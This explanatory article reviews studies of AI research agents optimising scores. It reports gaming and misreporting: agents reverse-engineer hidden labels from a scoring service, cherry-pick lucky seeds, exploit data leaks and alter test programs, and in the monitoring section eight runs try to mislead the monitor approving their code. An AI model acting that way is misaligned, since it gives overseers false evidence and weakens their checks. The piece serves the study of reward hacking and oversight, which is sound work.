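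In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but could read the others' findings on a forum and download their code. In bandit terms, an action was a training method, the context was the shared findings and code, and the reward was the PGR.

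Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. To get a reward, an agent sent its predictions to a scoring service on another machine, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this any number of times.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The difference is very large, though the comparison somewhat favours the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in only about 112 hours, and they were tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones.

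Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

While developing the system, Wen and colleagues also considered an evolutionary search, which picks and modifies ideas by their PGR alone. They argue that this may abandon a good idea after one run with a bad setting, whereas an agent can read the training log, fix the setting and try again. They haven't tested this at full scale, but their argument is a reason to give a research system the logs as context as well as the reward.

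### Tests on other tasks and on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct, tasks the agents had not used in the search. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

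Wen and colleagues tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's own leanings, and corrects the labels before training. On the production data, those leanings were too weak for the method to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured them too crudely.

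According to the full report, the method used in this test had scored 0.78 in the search, while others had scored 0.93 and 0.97. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless describes it as the agents' most effective method. The test is weak evidence about the best method because of this difference in scores, but it shows that a high PGR on two small models may not carry over to a large one.

### Raising the score without the teacher

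PGR is supposed to reward methods that would still work if nobody had an answer key. The agents found several ways to raise it that would be useless in that situation:

- They found patterns in the data that gave away many of the correct answers.
- They checked some programming answers directly, without using the teacher or the student.
- They repeated runs with different random seeds, kept the lucky ones and built on them.
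- They used the scoring service's replies to work out some of the hidden labels.

Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent this. In the coding data, for instance, they balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not predict the label. They had not foreseen any of the hacks the agents found, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected hacks.

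Wen and colleagues stopped using mathematics and coding for the search because of the first two kinds of hack, and kept them for testing finished methods. A search on those tasks would have rewarded agents for bypassing the teacher. The chat task was harder to hack, probably because no calculation can determine which reply people prefer. But lucky seeds and leaked labels can raise the score on any of the three tasks, so the 0.97 may be somewhat inflated even without the disqualified entries. The 0.94 on mathematics makes it unlikely that most of the gain was false.

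### Why limiting submissions hardly helped

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how many scores agents could request suppressed the hacks only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared. Exploiting a pattern in the data also works however rarely an agent requests a score. A limit of ten submissions would leave the search with almost no reward to learn from.

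Organisers of machine-learning competitions have long had a similar problem. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, and competitors use it to design their next entry. Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* that the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 makes the error ten times as large.

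Their alternative reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The guaranteed limit on the error then grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the same increase raises it by only about 44%. But an agent can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, much as in the architecture search, where every design that missed the record earned zero. The rule also doesn't prevent methods from exploiting patterns in the data, because those methods do score well on that data.

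Luck alone can also raise the PGR, because the best of many test scores tends to be too high. If the gap is 20 percentage points, a lucky gain of 3 points in accuracy would add 0.15 to the PGR.

### How often agents take a shortcut

Anthropic's report doesn't give the share of attempts that involved gaming. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven agents on three kinds of small prediction task. Each task has a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. The agents don't need the shortcut, and they are told to get the best public score.

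One task resembles predicting how much customers will spend, with the same customers appearing in the training data and the public test. About 40% of the variation comes from features that also work for new customers, 40% from a fixed amount specific to each customer, and 20% from noise. A model that uses only the features can explain 40% of the variation. An agent that looks up each customer's past spending can explain 75% or more on the public test, but this doesn't help on the hidden test, where all the customers are new. In another task, the test set contains near-copies of training examples. In the last, the labels are coin flips, so the right conclusion is that nothing can predict them.

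Two LLM judges classified each run, and on average they counted 57.1% as reward hacking. In half of the runs, the instructions included a warning against shortcuts of this kind:

| Agent | Hacking without warning | Hacking with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
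| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among those that did, the rate was 46.8%. The warning clearly helped with GPT-5.4, but the average fell by only 6.2 percentage points.

Whether all of these runs count as hacking is debatable. Agents that didn't get the warning had not been told that the real goal was to predict new customers, and using a known customer's past spending is good practice when the same customers will come back. The runs with the warning are stronger evidence of hacking, because the warning explicitly covered overlap and duplication and the rate was still 54.0%. In 59% of the runs that both judges called hacking, the agent had written that it was using the shortcut or that the method might not be valid.

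The rate also depended heavily on the task. It was 82.5% with repeated customers, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. In a few preliminary runs of Karpathy's autoresearch, Prasad and colleagues saw no clear cheating, even after they put the agents under pressure.

Selecting agents by a numerical score does not always make gaming worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote an agent's software and kept versions with better scores. On 38 separate programming tests, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for a late version. It isn't known which changes caused the drop, and some of it could be chance because there were only 38 tests.

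### How well judges recognised the shortcuts

The two judges in BaitBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of the runs. Prasad and colleagues also compared them with human labels, mostly on cases where the judges had disagreed. In the 25 cases where everyone gave a clear verdict, each judge matched the human label 19 times. The judges are probably more accurate in general, since these cases were unusually hard.

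More worryingly, the human disagreed with both judges in five of the 23 labelled cases where the judges agreed. Here too, judges can agree because they share an error.

The judges also had unusually good evidence, because they knew which shortcut each task contained and saw the score on the hidden test. For the two tasks with numerical predictions, the public and hidden errors typically differed by about 1.0 in hacked runs and 0.01 in the others. With coin flips, where there was more room for interpretation, agreement fell to 86.4%. A judge in a real research loop would usually have to find an unknown shortcut without a hidden score.

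### Fresh data and new tasks

Testing on held-out data, which the agents can't use during the search, is a good way to expose lucky seeds and leaked labels, because neither helps with different questions. But it exposes a shortcut that relies on a pattern in the data only if the held-out questions lack that pattern. Prasad and colleagues could remove the shortcut from their hidden tests because they had planted it. In Anthropic's mathematics and coding tasks, some of the held-out questions were harder or came from other sources, but the shortcuts worked on those too.

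Testing a method on a new task is stricter, since few patterns occur in both chat preferences and mathematics. It requires another dataset and, for a production model, expensive training runs. A failure is also hard to interpret. The method that did badly on coding did so because it depended on an ability that the student lacked there, not because it was cheating.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built such checks into the search. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that make small models less prone to ten faults, such as deception or flattery. For each fault, the reward was the geometric mean of scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score had the same form as PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean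 of 0.43, so an agent gains little by doing well on some benchmarks and badly on another.

The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Another benchmark stayed hidden throughout the search, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues used only one benchmark as the reward, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that combining several benchmarks helped.

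Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they ran a further test with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods improved on the untrained models in almost every comparison.

In a separate search, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the trial on Sonnet 4, but Petri supplied both the search's reward and the final score, so the 65% does not come from a test on fresh data.

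### Reading the code and the record

Anthropic recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods. Someone inspecting a method can see whether it uses the teacher, which a PGR score would not show. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

Reading only the final code may not be enough to detect hacking. In BaitBench's coin-flip task, both judges labeled 41 runs as hacking, and in all 41 the evidence was in the record of the agent's work rather than in the submitted program. An agent that has tried hundreds of versions and kept the luckiest can submit code that looks normal.

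The main drawback of having researchers check the methods is the time it takes. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues produced 1,601 methods. Checking them all at half an hour each would take about 800 hours and cost about $120,000 at the $150 an hour that the study's human participants earned. The agents themselves cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

Chen and colleagues therefore left most of the checking to a language model. Before each run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change later. A monitor then compared the paper with the code and blocked methods that broke the rules. After the search, another monitor read the full records and found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the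 monitor that approved its code.

The 2.4% rate is far below the rates in BaitBench, but the tasks and models were different, and it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

Human inspection has a similar weakness. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If reviewers reject every flawed method they recognise, only the flawed methods they don't recognise survive. Inspection is still worthwhile, but the longer the search runs, the weaker the evidence that a method which passes is sound.

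### Revising the objective during the search

The remedies described so far keep the score fixed and check the result of optimising it. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) change the score during the search. Their agents, based on GPT-5.2, write programs for a logic puzzle in which many true-or-false variables must satisfy a long list of conditions. The goal is a program that solves large puzzles in few steps. Testing programs on large puzzles takes a lot of computation, so an expert wrote an objective that estimates performance on 2,000-variable puzzles from results on smaller ones.

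That objective has a weakness. It ranked one program second because the program's results on small puzzles followed a neat curve, although nobody had tested it on puzzles with more than 320 variables. A program that had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables came sixth.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model write further objectives during the search, for a total of 42. Each one ranks all the programs, and its vote has a weight proportional to

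max(0, median agreement with the other objectives) × 0.9^age

where agreement is Kendall's τ and age counts the rounds since the objective was written. For example, an objective with a median agreement of 0.6 that is five rounds old gets 0.35, a new one with 0.4 gets 0.40, and one that mostly disagrees with the rest gets nothing. Another agent reviews the objectives and can raise or lower their weights. The combined vote put the barely tested program in 172nd place.

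It is less clear whether this leads to better programs. Zhang and colleagues compared searches by the largest puzzle size at which the best program solved more than half of the puzzles. All searches started from a program that scored 453 variables on this measure.

| Objective | Largest size solved |
|---|---|
| Combined vote, with review | 1,280 |
| Combined vote, without review | 905 |
| Expert's objective, first search | 2,560 |
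| Expert's objective, second search | 640 |

The fixed objective produced both the best and the worst result here, and its best program was also the fastest they measured. The combined vote may be more dependable, but each result comes from a single search, and an earlier search with the combined vote reached 1,810.

Voting protects against a single unusual objective but not against an error that most objectives share. A group of 23 similar objectives held 74% of the weight, and the reviewing agent's changes raised this to 90%. All 42 objectives also use the same experimental results, so leaked answers or an altered test could distort them all. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, some agents altered the test programs, and Zhang and colleagues responded by limiting what each agent could change. They also needed a fixed measure to compare the searches, and they chose it themselves.
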